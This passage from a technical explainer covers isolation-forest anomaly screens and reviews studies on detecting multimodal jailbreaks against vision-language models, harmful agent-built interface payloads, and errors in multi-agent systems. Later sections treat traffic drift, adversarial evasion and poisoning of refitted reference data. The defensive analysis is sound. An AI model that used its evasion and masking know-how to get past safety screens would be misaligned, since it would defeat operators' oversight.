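- **visual uniqueness** = D(Pₘ ‖ Pₜ)
- **text uniqueness** = D(Pₘ ‖ Pᵥ)
- **redundancy** = 1 − JSD(Pₜ, Pᵥ)
- **synergy** = (H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ))/2 − H(Pₘ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows when the first distribution gives weight to tokens that are improbable under the second. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Synergy is positive if entropy is lower with both inputs than it is on average with only one.

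For a simplified example, suppose the answer can start with only two tokens. In the harmless case, the question alone gives them probabilities of 50% and 50%, the picture gives 90% and 10%, and the two together give 95% and 5%. In the conflicting case, the question gives 90% and 10%, the picture gives 10% and 90%, and the two together give 50% and 50%. The flow vectors, in bits, are:

| | Visual uniqueness | Text uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
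|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Conflicting | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

Visual uniqueness barely changes, but the other three numbers differ greatly. With only four features, a path of eight cuts is likely to use several of the informative ones.

Yeon and colleagues fitted a forest of 100 trees on flow vectors from 10,000 harmless pairs of pictures and questions, though 2,000 worked almost as well. They compared it with a one-class SVM and an autoencoder, which also learned only from harmless pairs, and with two supervised networks trained on attacks from one public collection. These are the AUROCs on that collection and on two others:

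| Detector | Collection used to train the supervised networks | VLSafe | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Autoencoder | 0.785 | 0.634 | 0.605 |
| One-class SVM | 0.742 | 0.591 | 0.545 |
| Supervised network on flow vectors | 0.982 | 0.612 | 0.558 |
| Supervised network on raw model outputs | 0.961 | 0.724 | 0.681 |

The supervised network on flow vectors was nearly perfect on attacks from the collection it was trained on, but only slightly better than guessing on VLSU. The forest did worse than the network on the known attacks but much better on VLSU. This is good evidence for fitting a screen on harmless inputs when the operator can't predict what attacks will look like.

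The forest's large lead over the other two detectors trained on harmless pairs is harder to explain. All three used the same four features, and Yeon and colleagues report that synergy alone gave an AUROC above 0.88 on the attack collections. The one-class SVM had synergy among its features but scored only 0.545, so poor settings or unscaled features seem a likely cause.

The forest does no better than synergy alone on VLSafe and VLSU. Its other features may help more with unusual but harmless inputs. Removing visual uniqueness lowered the AUROC by 0.150 on VizWiz, a collection of often blurred photographs taken by blind people. An operator should still compare the forest with a threshold on synergy before adopting it.

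The flow vectors matter more than the choice of detector. Yeon and colleagues also applied the same anomaly detection procedure directly to the model's last hidden layer instead of to flow vectors. One kind of attack that combines text and pictures succeeded 96% of the time against the model LLaVA-1.5 with no defense, 53% with hidden-layer screening, and 9% with flow-vector screening. The hidden-layer screen also blocked more harmless requests, which lowered accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for flow vectors.

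Attack success rates can make a screen look better than it is, because some attacks fail without any screen. On the same model and one of the attack collections, FlowGuard reduced the success rate of a text-only attack from 58.4% to 14.2%, stopping 76% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The equivalent figure for attacks that used pictures was about 88% to 91%. The weaker result for text makes sense because FlowGuard looks for conflict between a picture and a question.

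Some of the reported figures are difficult to reconcile. Yeon and colleagues compared several values of the contamination setting, with these results:

| Contamination setting | False alarm rate | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| Automatic | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The paper presents the automatic setting as a better trade-off, but in scikit-learn, contamination changes only the threshold, and a stricter threshold on the same forest can't flag more attacks. The automatic setting's false alarm rate is between 1.3% and 5.2%, so its success rate should be between 9.5% and 11.4%. A separate breakdown by type of attack also gives AUROCs of at least 0.90 on all three collections, higher than the forest's 0.878 and 0.885 in the detector comparison. The broad ranking of the methods may well hold, but an operator should set the threshold using its own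 harmless traffic.

FlowGuard can work without hidden layers by using the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some companies provide to customers who rent their models. With this limited access to GPT-4.1-mini, the average attack success rate was 10.4%. The three runs and the scoring take about 1.3 seconds per input, which a customer waiting for an answer might notice.

### Interfaces built by agents

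An AI agent can build a loan application page by sending a payload, a structured description of the buttons, forms and data that the customer's browser should display. A payload can follow every formatting rule and still be harmful, so *AegisUI* tests whether anomaly detectors can catch such payloads before the page appears.

The dataset contains 3,000 harmless payloads and 1,000 attacks, all synthetic. The attacks fall into five kinds: phishing forms, data leaks, abnormal layouts, manipulative interfaces and workflows with steps out of order. Software reduces each payload to 18 features, such as the number of components, the depth of the layout, the average label length and the number of links to data sources.

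The table compares the isolation forest of 300 trees with an autoencoder and a random forest, which learns from labelled attacks. The test set had 600 harmless payloads and 200 attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 87 | 28 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | 147 | 39 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | 148 | 3 | 0.952 |

The isolation forest missed more than half of the attacks, but the comparison with the autoencoder isn't fair. The autoencoder was trained only on harmless payloads, while a quarter of the isolation forest's training payloads were attacks. If each tree used the default 256 payloads, about 64 of them were attacks, enough to make many attacks look ordinary. Fitting the isolation forest on harmless payloads alone would have been a better test. The random forest was trained on all five kinds of attack, so its results don't show how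 it would handle a new kind.

Abnormal layouts were the easiest to detect and manipulative interfaces the hardest. An abnormal layout changes the number of components and the depth of the page, and extreme values on those features are easy to isolate. But only 75 of the 1,000 attacks were abnormal layouts, while 207 were manipulative interfaces.

The manipulative interfaces are the attacks that change one or two button labels, which barely affects the features. The average payload has about 20 components. Even if only half of them had labels, making one label ten characters longer would raise the average label length by about one character.

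One feature does target this kind of attack. It counts the buttons that combine a harmless-sounding label with a risky action, and divides by the number of components. In a typical payload, one such button gives a value of 0.05. If harmless payloads never contain these buttons, the value is always zero in clean reference data, and an isolation forest can't split on a feature that never varies.

Including attacks in the reference data makes the mismatch feature usable, but similar attacks can then mask one another. A path of eight cuts also has only a 37% chance of including a cut on that feature, if each cut is equally likely to use any of the 18 features.

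A fixed rule that holds every payload with a mismatch would avoid both problems. It would catch the same attacks regardless of the other 17 features and be easier to explain to reviewers. It would still miss labels and actions that aren't on its lists, and changing the detector can't fix that.

### Mistakes in multi-agent systems

An operator running several agents may also want to catch honest mistakes before one agent passes them to another. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from puzzles that resemble escape rooms. Agents plan which puzzle to attempt, observe clues, solve mathematical or coding problems, call tools and check results. Every step has a known correct answer, so software can label each action as right or wrong without human reviewers.

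One study tested 25 detection methods on data from five language models. The data contained 17,180 actions, 19.7% of which were anomalies, meaning steps the agent got wrong. The methods' inputs included token counts, embeddings, graphs of the agents' interactions and the raw text.

The methods depended heavily on labels, which helped about one and a half times as much as they did on ADBench's ordinary tables. This is a poor sign for an isolation forest, whose main attraction is that it needs no labels. Performance also varied with the language model behind the agents, and mistakes in long chains of reasoning were among the hardest to detect.

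Isolation forests define anomalies by their unusual feature values, which helps to explain these results. An agent that writes £4,120 instead of £4,210 uses about as many tokens as one that writes the correct amount, and the two messages have almost the same embedding, so the wrong message isn't unusual on either feature.

Mistakes may not even be rare. When agents had to apply their results to finish a puzzle, those using GPT-4.1 got the step wrong 58.5% of the time. A forest fitted on such actions would treat mistakes as normal and might give correct actions higher anomaly scores. Checking steps went wrong only about 1% of the time on average. An operator could fit a separate forest for each type of step, but would first need to know which steps usually go right.

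Catching a mistake early also matters. Ma and colleagues found that an error in reading a clue often led to errors in later steps, and that the action where a chain of errors began was especially hard to detect. If a screen flags only the final failure, the operator has little chance to prevent it. Watching only for failed tasks would also miss the 7.7% to 30.4% of wrong actions, depending on the model, that occurred in puzzles the agents still solved.

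For agents that handle loan applications, the lender could use a forest to flag unusually long exchanges, repeated tool calls or sudden jumps in processing time, since a few numbers describe these well. Separate software would be better for finding wrong repayment figures, because it could recalculate them from the loan amount, interest rate and term.

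## When ordinary traffic changes

An isolation forest and its threshold are based on traffic from one period. If traffic changes later, new ordinary inputs may differ from the old ones and score high, so false alarms rise. New anomalies may also look like the old ordinary inputs and score low, so the detection rate falls.

### Why false alarms rise and detection falls

False alarms can rise even if no new kind of input appears. Suppose a payment company's screen flags 1% of ordinary requests. It flags a quarter of overseas payments, which make up 2% of ordinary traffic, but only 0.5% of everything else. If the overseas share grows to 18%, the overall false alarm rate rises to about 5%.

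On a million requests a day, that means about 50,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If the screen still catches 800 of the day's 1,000 anomalies, its precision drops from 7.4% to 1.6%. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags would take about 4,200 hours a day, up from 900. More than nine in ten of the false alarms would be overseas payments, so the customers making them would bear nearly all of the delay.

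A fall in detection is harder to notice. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% and the false alarm rate stays at 1%, the total number of flags drops only from 10,790 to 10,390 a day. The normal difference in traffic between a Monday and a Saturday could easily hide a drop that small.

Both failures can happen together. In a tree grown on the values 1 to 5, the end values score 0.57 and the middle value scores 0.45. Suppose ordinary values later move to between 6 and 10. No cut falls outside the range of the reference data, so the new values all score 0.57, the same as an anomaly at 100. But an anomaly at 3 scores 0.45, lower than every ordinary input, because the tree was grown on the old values.

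### Ten years of network traffic

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) saw something similar happen to real detectors. They used records of network connections from Kyoto University, collected between 2006 and 2015. Each record has 14 features, such as the connection's duration and the number of bytes sent. They fitted each detector on ordinary traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested it on other traffic from the same years and on traffic from two later periods.

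The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors. XGBoost learned from labelled attacks, and the others learned only from ordinary traffic.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| One-class SVM | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.496 |
| XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.387 |

In the last period, the forest ranked a random anomaly above a random ordinary connection only 27% of the time. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.728, but an operator without labels could not have known that. None of the eleven detectors that worked without labelled attacks had an AUROC above 0.504, about the same as guessing. XGBoost, which was trained with labels, also fell from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

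To find out why, Dragoi and colleagues measured the distance between different years' data, based on how far the points in one set would have to move to match another. Ordinary traffic from 2014 and 2015 was far from the ordinary traffic used for fitting, while anomalies from those years were close to it. One possible cause is that the share of DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

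The forest's decline between 2010 and 2013 may have had more to do with how the researchers prepared the data. They had converted three numerical features into categories to suit a language model they were also testing, and used the same categories for every detector. When they gave the forest the original numbers, its AUROC was 0.944 in the first period, 0.951 in the second and 0.328 in the third, so it worked as well as ever for three years and then failed badly. A forest's age may therefore be a poor guide to when it needs refitting.

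The data may exaggerate the collapse because the ordinary traffic came from a single server that handled email and DNS for one domain. A change in how people used that server could alter most of the ordinary traffic at once. A lender's applications come from thousands of unconnected people, so they would usually change more gradually. The data come from honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, and 89.5% of the connections are labelled as anomalies, though this high share doesn't itself distort the AUROC. The labels came from security software and fixed rules, which may have missed some attacks.

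### Harmless conversations from new sources

New topics can cause false alarms in screens for language models. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors on about 206,000 safe examples, including maths problems, programming tasks and general instructions. Their detectors read a model's internal representation at the last token of its answer, so an operator could use them to withhold an answer but not to stop a prompt before the model processes it.

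The simpler of the two detectors converts the representation into 16,384 features, only about a hundred of which are active for a typical input. It then groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. The anomaly score is the distance from a new input to the centre of the nearest cluster, measured on the most often active features.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe examples, then tested it on two harmless collections that were absent from the fitting data, one of everyday situations to complete and one of requests for help. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of these examples, depending on the language model.

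They then recalibrated it with a small labelled sample, about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 from the new harmless collections (1% of each). They replaced each score s with a·s + b, with separate values of a and b for each cluster. A cluster with few labelled examples kept values close to those fitted on the whole sample. The table shows the effect on the new harmless examples and on unsafe ones, with the threshold still set to flag 5% of familiar safe examples.

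| Language model | False alarms before | False alarms after | Unsafe caught before | Unsafe caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |

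Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster worked because the new harmless examples and the unsafe ones were concentrated in different clusters. Half of the new harmless examples were in one to three clusters, and half of the unsafe ones were in two to nine others, so lowering the scores in the first set of clusters had little effect on the second. Rescaling all the scores in the same way would not have helped, because it would have left their order unchanged.

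The improvement in detection may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the main comparison, the same detector caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe examples before any recalibration, at the same 5% false alarm rate. That comparison averaged results across three categories of unsafe content, while this one pooled them, but the difference seems too large for that to explain fully. The fall in false alarms doesn't depend on these figures.

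The recalibration also used labelled examples from the two collections it was tested on. It can correct the scores for a new kind of harmless conversation once somebody has noticed and labelled it, but there is no evidence here that it would help with the next kind. Chen and colleagues warn that without such a correction, an operator may respond to the false alarms by loosening the threshold, which would let more unsafe content through.

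They compared their detectors with several others, including the Mahalanobis distance and a one-class SVM, but not with an isolation forest. A forest fitted on a fixed set of safe examples could have the same problem, though perhaps to a very different degree. The lender could set a separate threshold for each type of loan, which would be similar to their recalibration.

### Noticing a change

The share of inputs that the screen flags is the easiest thing to watch. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the payment company expects about 10,000 false alarms a day, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than 200. A lender with 1,000 applications a day expects about ten, give or take three. It could easily get 15 in one day by chance, but an average of 15 a day over twenty days would be strong evidence of a change.

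When the share of flagged inputs rises, the extra flags could be attacks or new ordinary traffic, so staff have to review a sample to find out. Spot checks of the inputs the screen let through will rarely find missed anomalies, so the lender also needs to test the screen on recently confirmed frauds.

Watching the distribution of scores can reveal a change before many inputs cross the threshold. The lender can divide the scores into ranges and compare the share of applications in each range with its share during calibration. If p is the old share and q is the new one, a common measure of the difference is the sum of (q − p) × ln(q/p) over all ranges. Lenders call this the population stability index and often treat a value above 0.25 as a major change.

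The same measure works for individual features. The index is 0.87 for the rise in DNS traffic from 4% to 37%, with all other traffic as a second category. Dragoi and colleagues used the measure, under the name Jeffreys divergence, to compare features from year to year, but they caution that differences in single features don't reliably predict how well a detector will perform on new data. A feature can change a lot without affecting the scores, and the relationship between two features can change while the distribution of each stays the same.

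A conformal test for change gives a formal limit on how often the monitoring itself raises a false alarm. One version works like a running bet that traffic has changed:

1. Start with an imaginary £1.
2. Rank each new input's score among the calibration scores and all earlier new scores, and calculate its p-value.
3. Multiply the money by 3 if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and by 0.979 otherwise.
4. Report a change if the money reaches £1,000.

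If nothing has changed, at most 1% of the p-values should be that low. The average multiplier is then at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.979, which is just under 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then limits the chance of the money ever reaching £1,000 to one in a thousand, however long the test runs.

If 5% of the new inputs have such low p-values, the money typically reaches £1,000 after about 200 inputs. This assumes a calibration set much larger than 200, because the new scores are added to the comparison and gradually make later high scores less surprising.

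The test assumes that the inputs are exchangeable until the change happens, but real traffic rarely is. If unusual payments are more common at night, the test may report a change every evening. The payment company could run a separate test for each hour of the day, but that would require more calibration data. The test also can't detect a change that leaves the scores the same, such as fraudsters learning to imitate ordinary customers.

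### Refitting on recent traffic

The simplest response to a change is to fit a new forest on a moving window, such as the last 30 days of traffic. This assumes that recent traffic is mostly ordinary and that the near future will resemble it.

The length of the window determines how quickly the forest adapts. Suppose the lender starts offering heat-pump loans, which soon make up 5% of applications and initially score 0.71. By the rough calculation used earlier for contamination, their scores drop below the lender's threshold of 0.60 once they make up about 2% of the reference data, or about five applications per tree. If the lender refits every night, they reach that share in about three days with a 7-day window, 12 days with a 30-day window and 36 days with a 90-day window. Their scores could take longer to drop below the threshold in practice, because the calculation assumes the new applications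 are nearly identical.

A short window adapts quickly but can leave out regular events. A 7-day window usually excludes the end of the previous month, so payday payments could look unusual every month. The lender could instead draw half its reference data from the last 30 days and half from the past year. Old kinds of application would then look ordinary for longer, even if they had become suspicious.

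The new forest would also adapt to a gang that sent 5% of the applications, and somebody who understood the schedule could exploit this. Leaving flagged applications out of the window would avoid the problem, but the screen would then keep flagging honest heat-pump customers. The best option is to have people review a sample of the flagged applications and add the ordinary ones to the window, with enough weight to also represent the ordinary ones that nobody reviewed.

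Adding newer training data does not always help. Dragoi and colleagues tested this with a small language model that learned to predict missing values in the network records. When they trained it on data from 2006 and 2007, its AUROC was 0.941 on traffic from 2013 and 0.286 on traffic from 2014. Training on all the data from 2006 to 2010 lowered these to 0.819 and 0.212. A version in which each year's model also learned to imitate the previous year's reached 0.860 on the 2013 traffic, but only 0.231 on the 2014 traffic.

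These experiments are a good reason to compare the old and new forests before switching. The lender can score the same recent applications with both, review the ones on which they disagree, and check that the new forest still catches known frauds. However, the experiments didn't involve an isolation forest, and they didn't test a moving window, because the later models kept all the older data and none of them learned from anything after 2010.

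The lender could easily grow new trees every hour, but it would also have to calibrate each new forest. A lender whose traffic changes slowly could reasonably start by refitting the forest monthly, and also whenever monitoring shows a change.

Frequent refitting can also hide a change. If the lender resets the threshold every night to flag 1% of recent traffic, it will flag about 1% whether or not anything has changed. To measure longer trends, it should keep an old forest running with a fixed threshold and log the scores without acting on them.

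If the screen is meant to catch inputs that the loan model can't handle, the lender should test or retrain the model on heat-pump applications before a refitted forest starts passing them.

### Forests for continuous streams

Several variants of the isolation forest update automatically. They are most useful for fast streams, such as network traffic, where a nightly refit would be too slow.

iForestASD, from 2013, divides the stream into windows and scores each one with the current forest. If the share of anomalies in a window exceeds a preset limit, it discards the forest and grows a new one on that window. This assumes that the operator knows roughly how common anomalies are, and that a sudden increase in flags means ordinary traffic has changed. During a flood of malicious requests, that second assumption is wrong, and the new forest would treat the flood as ordinary.

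The robust random cut forest, from 2016, updates its trees one point at a time, inserting each new point and optionally deleting the oldest. It chooses the feature for each cut with a probability proportional to the feature's range, while an ordinary isolation forest gives every feature the same chance. This rule allows an updated tree to follow the same probability distribution as one grown from scratch on the current points. It also makes the cuts depend on the features' units. If income ranges over £400,000 and the loan term over 60 months, nearly every cut will fall on income unless the lender rescales the features.

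The method scores a point by how much removing it would change the rest of the tree. The score also accounts for removing the point together with its near neighbours, which helps with masking.

Online Isolation Forest (2024) stores a count of the points in each region of its trees instead of the points themselves. It splits a region once enough points have landed there, and merges the parts again when old points leave the window and the count drops. The trees therefore grow deeper where traffic is dense and become shallow again where traffic has stopped.

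All three methods still depend on choosing how much of the past to keep. They also make it harder to set a threshold with conformal p-values, because the forest keeps changing after calibration.

### Weighting the calibration set

If only the mix of traffic has changed, the lender or payment company can keep its forest and correct the p-values. An ordinary conformal p-value counts every calibration input equally. A weighted one gives more influence to the kinds of input that have become more common. For a new input with score s and weight w,

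p = (w + sum of wᵢ for calibration inputs with scores of at least s) / (w + sum of all wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration input i. An input's weight is the probability of such an input in current ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the calibration traffic. If all the weights are 1, this is the same as the unweighted formula.

In the payment company's example, overseas payments grew from 2% to 18% of ordinary traffic, so each has a weight of 9. Other payments fell from 98% to 82%, so each has a weight of 0.84. Suppose the calibration set contains 999 payments, of which 20 are overseas, and a new overseas payment scores as high as the 1% threshold. Five of the overseas calibration payments and five of the others score at least as high. The unweighted p-value is 11/1,000, or 1.1%. The weighted p-value is (9 + 5 × 9 + 5 × 0.84) / (9 + 999), or about 5.8%, because such scores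 have become more common.

The correction makes the calibration set less informative, because the result now depends heavily on 20 payments. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²). Here it is about 433, so the 999 weighted payments are roughly as informative as 433 equally weighted ones.

Weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value. An overseas payment that outscores the entire calibration set has a p-value of 9/1,008, or 0.9%, compared with 0.1% without weights. With only 99 calibration payments, two of them overseas, the minimum would be about 8%, so a screen with a 1% target could never flag an overseas payment.

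In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) measured how often this happens by testing conformal methods on nine public datasets. Anomalies made up about 5% of each test set, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. For each trial, they used labelled validation data to choose the best of six detectors, one of which was the isolation forest. The table gives average detection rates over 20 trials for five of the datasets.

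| Dataset | Calibration inputs | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, randomised | Weighted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 42% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Cardio | 827 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On WDBC, weighting eliminated every detection. The randomised version avoids the minimum by multiplying the new input's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This recovered some detections, but whether an extreme input is flagged can now depend on that random number, and a customer whose payment was held would have good reason to object to that.

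The smoothed version replaces the individual calibration scores with a continuous weighted curve and uses the area under the curve beyond the new score as the p-value. It detected the most anomalies on every dataset in the table except Musk, where every method found them all. The guarantee is only approximate, though it improves as the calibration set grows. On the Satellite dataset, the average false discovery rate was 11.2%, slightly above the target.

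Hennhöfer and Preisach split each dataset at random, so the calibration and test inputs came from the same distribution. Their results therefore show how much weighting hurts when there is no shift to correct, but not how much it helps when traffic changes.

The weights are also difficult to estimate. Hennhöfer and Preisach trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an input that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new has a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. They also limited the most extreme weights because a few very large ones could dominate the result.

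This approach assumes that recent traffic differs from the calibration set only in its mix of ordinary inputs. But recent traffic also contains anomalies, and the classifier may learn to recognise them as new. An anomaly would then get a large weight, which raises its own p-value and makes the screen less likely to flag it. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of input that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

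Lee and colleagues explain that weighted p-values also lose the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee for batches, because of how the p-values can depend on one another. One alternative makes a preliminary list of flags and then removes some of them, possibly at random. Lee and colleagues' own method uses weighted e-values, which keep the guarantee if the weights are correct. In simulations with isolation forests and 150 reference points, it detected substantially more anomalies than weighted methods that split the reference data. Those simulations used the true weights, which an operator would have to estimate.

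If the payment company can collect a few thousand recent payments and check that they are ordinary, it should use them as a new calibration set instead of weighting the old one. This needs no estimate of how the traffic has changed, and it covers kinds of payment that did not exist before. Weighting is most useful in the first days after a change in the mix of payments, when the company has many old calibration inputs but has checked few recent ones.

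## Inputs and training data shaped by an adversary

Customers whose habits change aren't trying to get past the screen, but an adversary may be. How well an isolation forest copes depends on what the adversary knows and can influence:

- A sender who doesn't know about the screen alters an application only to fool the loan model.
- A sender who suspects a screen also makes the application look ordinary.
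- A sender who expects the lender to refit the forest submits requests to change what the next forest will treat as ordinary.

The forest sometimes catches senders who are unaware of it. Against senders who know about it, the lender has to rely mostly on the choice of features and on how it collects its reference data.

### Senders who don't know about the screen

An adversarial input may differ only slightly from an ordinary one, which makes it hard for a forest to isolate. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) addressed this by fitting a forest on two numbers that tend to change when somebody has tampered with an image. The first is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on untouched images, which reconstructs heavily altered ones badly. The second is how much the classifier's output changes when it receives the reconstruction instead of the original. This number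 tends to be high for lightly altered images because reconstruction removes small alterations.

The detector used 100 trees fitted on 400 unaltered images. In tests with five published attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it caught every image altered by FGSM, BIM or PGD, and 79% to 85% of those altered by DeepFool or C&W. Both features were necessary because PGD images stood out only on the first and C&W images only on the second.

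The false alarm rate was 10%, measured on just 100 untouched images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the average detection rate was 82%. The reported precision implies that the detector also flagged 14 of the 50 untouched images in most tests and 23 of 50 in the C&W tests. One likely reason for these false alarms is that the second feature recorded only whether the classifier's label changed. The classifier was right about 71% of the time, so its label may often have changed on untouched images too.

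*SHIELD-IDS*, which treats every flagged input as malicious, applies the isolation forest to network traffic. Inputs that the forest does not flag go through a smoothing step and then a majority vote of six classifiers. The evaluation used three public traffic datasets and two attacks, FGSM against a neural network and ZOO against a random forest. The table gives the accuracy under attack on one of the datasets, CIC-IDS-2017.

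| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 72.0% |
| Random forest, no defence | 79.5% |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% |
| Full defence | 84.5% |
| Logistic regression, no defence | 86.0% |
| Support vector machine, no defence | 86.5% |

The full defence beat the undefended neural network by 12.5 percentage points. (The reported gain of 17.4 points is actually a relative increase of 17.4%.) But two classifiers with no defence did better than the full system.

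The designers didn't test the system with only the isolation forest removed, and they give no detection rate or false alarm rate for the forest. The closest comparison is between the majority vote and the full defence, which differ by 1.5 points, but that difference also includes the effect of smoothing. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, the full defence reached 89.5%, while several undefended classifiers reached 94.0%. The designers attribute the lower score mainly to the forest flagging legitimate traffic.

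The accuracy figures may also hide a worse problem, a complete failure on one class of inputs. If the reported averages are weighted by class size, every row of the table fits a test of 200 inputs, with 173 in one class and 27 in the other. On that reading, the full defence got none of the 27 right, while the undefended neural network got 11. A program that always gave the more common answer would score 86.5%, the same as the support vector machine. The designers don't say which class was smaller, so the full defence would have either missed every attack or called all the harmless traffic malicious.

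Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, independently tested a default isolation forest on inputs altered to fool three kinds of tree-based classifier. They used eight datasets and three sizes of alteration: the smallest that changed the classifier's answer, and limits of two and five times the typical smallest size. Here too, the forest did poorly in most settings. The exceptions were mainly the largest alterations on three datasets, where the altered inputs had started to move far from the training data.

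Their own detector uses the leaf an input reaches in each of the classifier's trees instead of the input's raw features. It finds the training example with the same predicted class whose leaves match best, then counts the trees in which the two still reach different leaves. This works because a small alteration can produce a combination of leaves that never occurred in training. On a housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, a classifier with only eight small trees had 385,214 possible combinations of leaves.

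The leaf-based detector gave the best results overall in these tests. If the lender's loan model consists of decision trees, the lender could compute this detector's score alongside the isolation forest's. The isolation forest would still be useful for unfamiliar applications, which are a different problem from slightly altered ones.

### Senders who try to look ordinary

*SHIELD-IDS* argues that gradient-based attacks can't target the isolation forest. A gradient shows how a tiny change in each feature would change a model's output. The forest's score stays the same until a feature crosses a cut point and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow.

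An isolation forest's outputs change in jumps, which rules out attacks that need its gradient but not other attacks. A sender can still query the system repeatedly to see which inputs get through, or copy feature values from ordinary customers. The designers' tests included ZOO, which needs only a model's outputs. Devos and colleagues also produced adversarial inputs for random forests and boosted trees, whose outputs change in jumps too. The designers leave attacks on their complete system to future work, so their results apply only to senders who don't take the screen into account.

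In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) found experimentally that harmful data points designed to avoid detection mostly received ordinary scores from detectors, including an isolation forest. A better threshold can't solve this, because the forest gives such points scores as ordinary as those of the AegisUI payloads that changed only a button label.

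The lender can instead choose features that are expensive to fake. A fraudster can type any income into a form, but has less control over the number of applications the lender has recorded from a device, or over how long an outside record shows somebody living at an address. To see how much the screen depends on each kind of feature, the lender can run a simple test on frauds it already knows about:

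1. Count how many of them the forest flags.
2. Replace the features that senders control with typical values, and count again.
3. Repeat with one of the harder features replaced as well.

Suppose the forest flags 90 of 200 known frauds. If it still flags 80 after step 2, false declarations alone would not defeat it. If it flags only 5 when the device count is also replaced, nearly all of the protection depends on that feature, and the lender should look for a second one that is equally hard to fake.

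Limiting applications per person slows a search, and hiding the score means the sender learns less from each attempt. The lender can also detect repeated queries by adding a feature that counts recent applications closely resembling the new one. A long series of small variations would then be unusual even if each application looks normal. Honest customers also correct mistakes and reapply, so a high count should lead to a review rather than an automatic refusal.

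A screen can reduce the harm done even by senders who get past it. A gang that has to keep the number of applications from each phone ordinary needs more phones to commit the same fraud, which costs it more.

### Requests sent to change the reference data

Refitting on recent traffic lets senders partly influence the next forest, because repeated anomalies mask one another. By the earlier estimate for heat-pump loans, a tight cluster of unusual applications can score below the lender's threshold once it makes up about 2% of the reference data. For a lender with 1,000 applications a day and a 30-day window, that is about 600 applications.

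Experiments are more reassuring, but they don't test this kind of cluster. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used sensor readings from a water treatment testbed. In two sets of tests, they added attack readings to the ordinary data used for fitting, choosing them at random in one set and by how close they were to the average ordinary reading in the other. In a third set, they added noise to ordinary readings instead. The added or altered readings amounted to 1% to 10% of the original data. F1, which combines precision and recall, ranges from 0 to 1.

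| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| k-NN | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The forest was the most stable detector, but it missed 41.6% of attacks even with clean data. The one-class SVM and principal component analysis were still more accurate than the forest after their largest drops in accuracy.

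Part of the contrast with k-NN may come from how the researchers split the data. They randomly assigned individual readings to fitting or testing, and readings taken moments apart can be almost identical. An attack reading in the test data could therefore have near copies among the added attack readings. Such copies strongly affect k-NN, which scores a reading by its fifth-nearest neighbour, but have much less effect on a forest whose trees each contain 256 readings.

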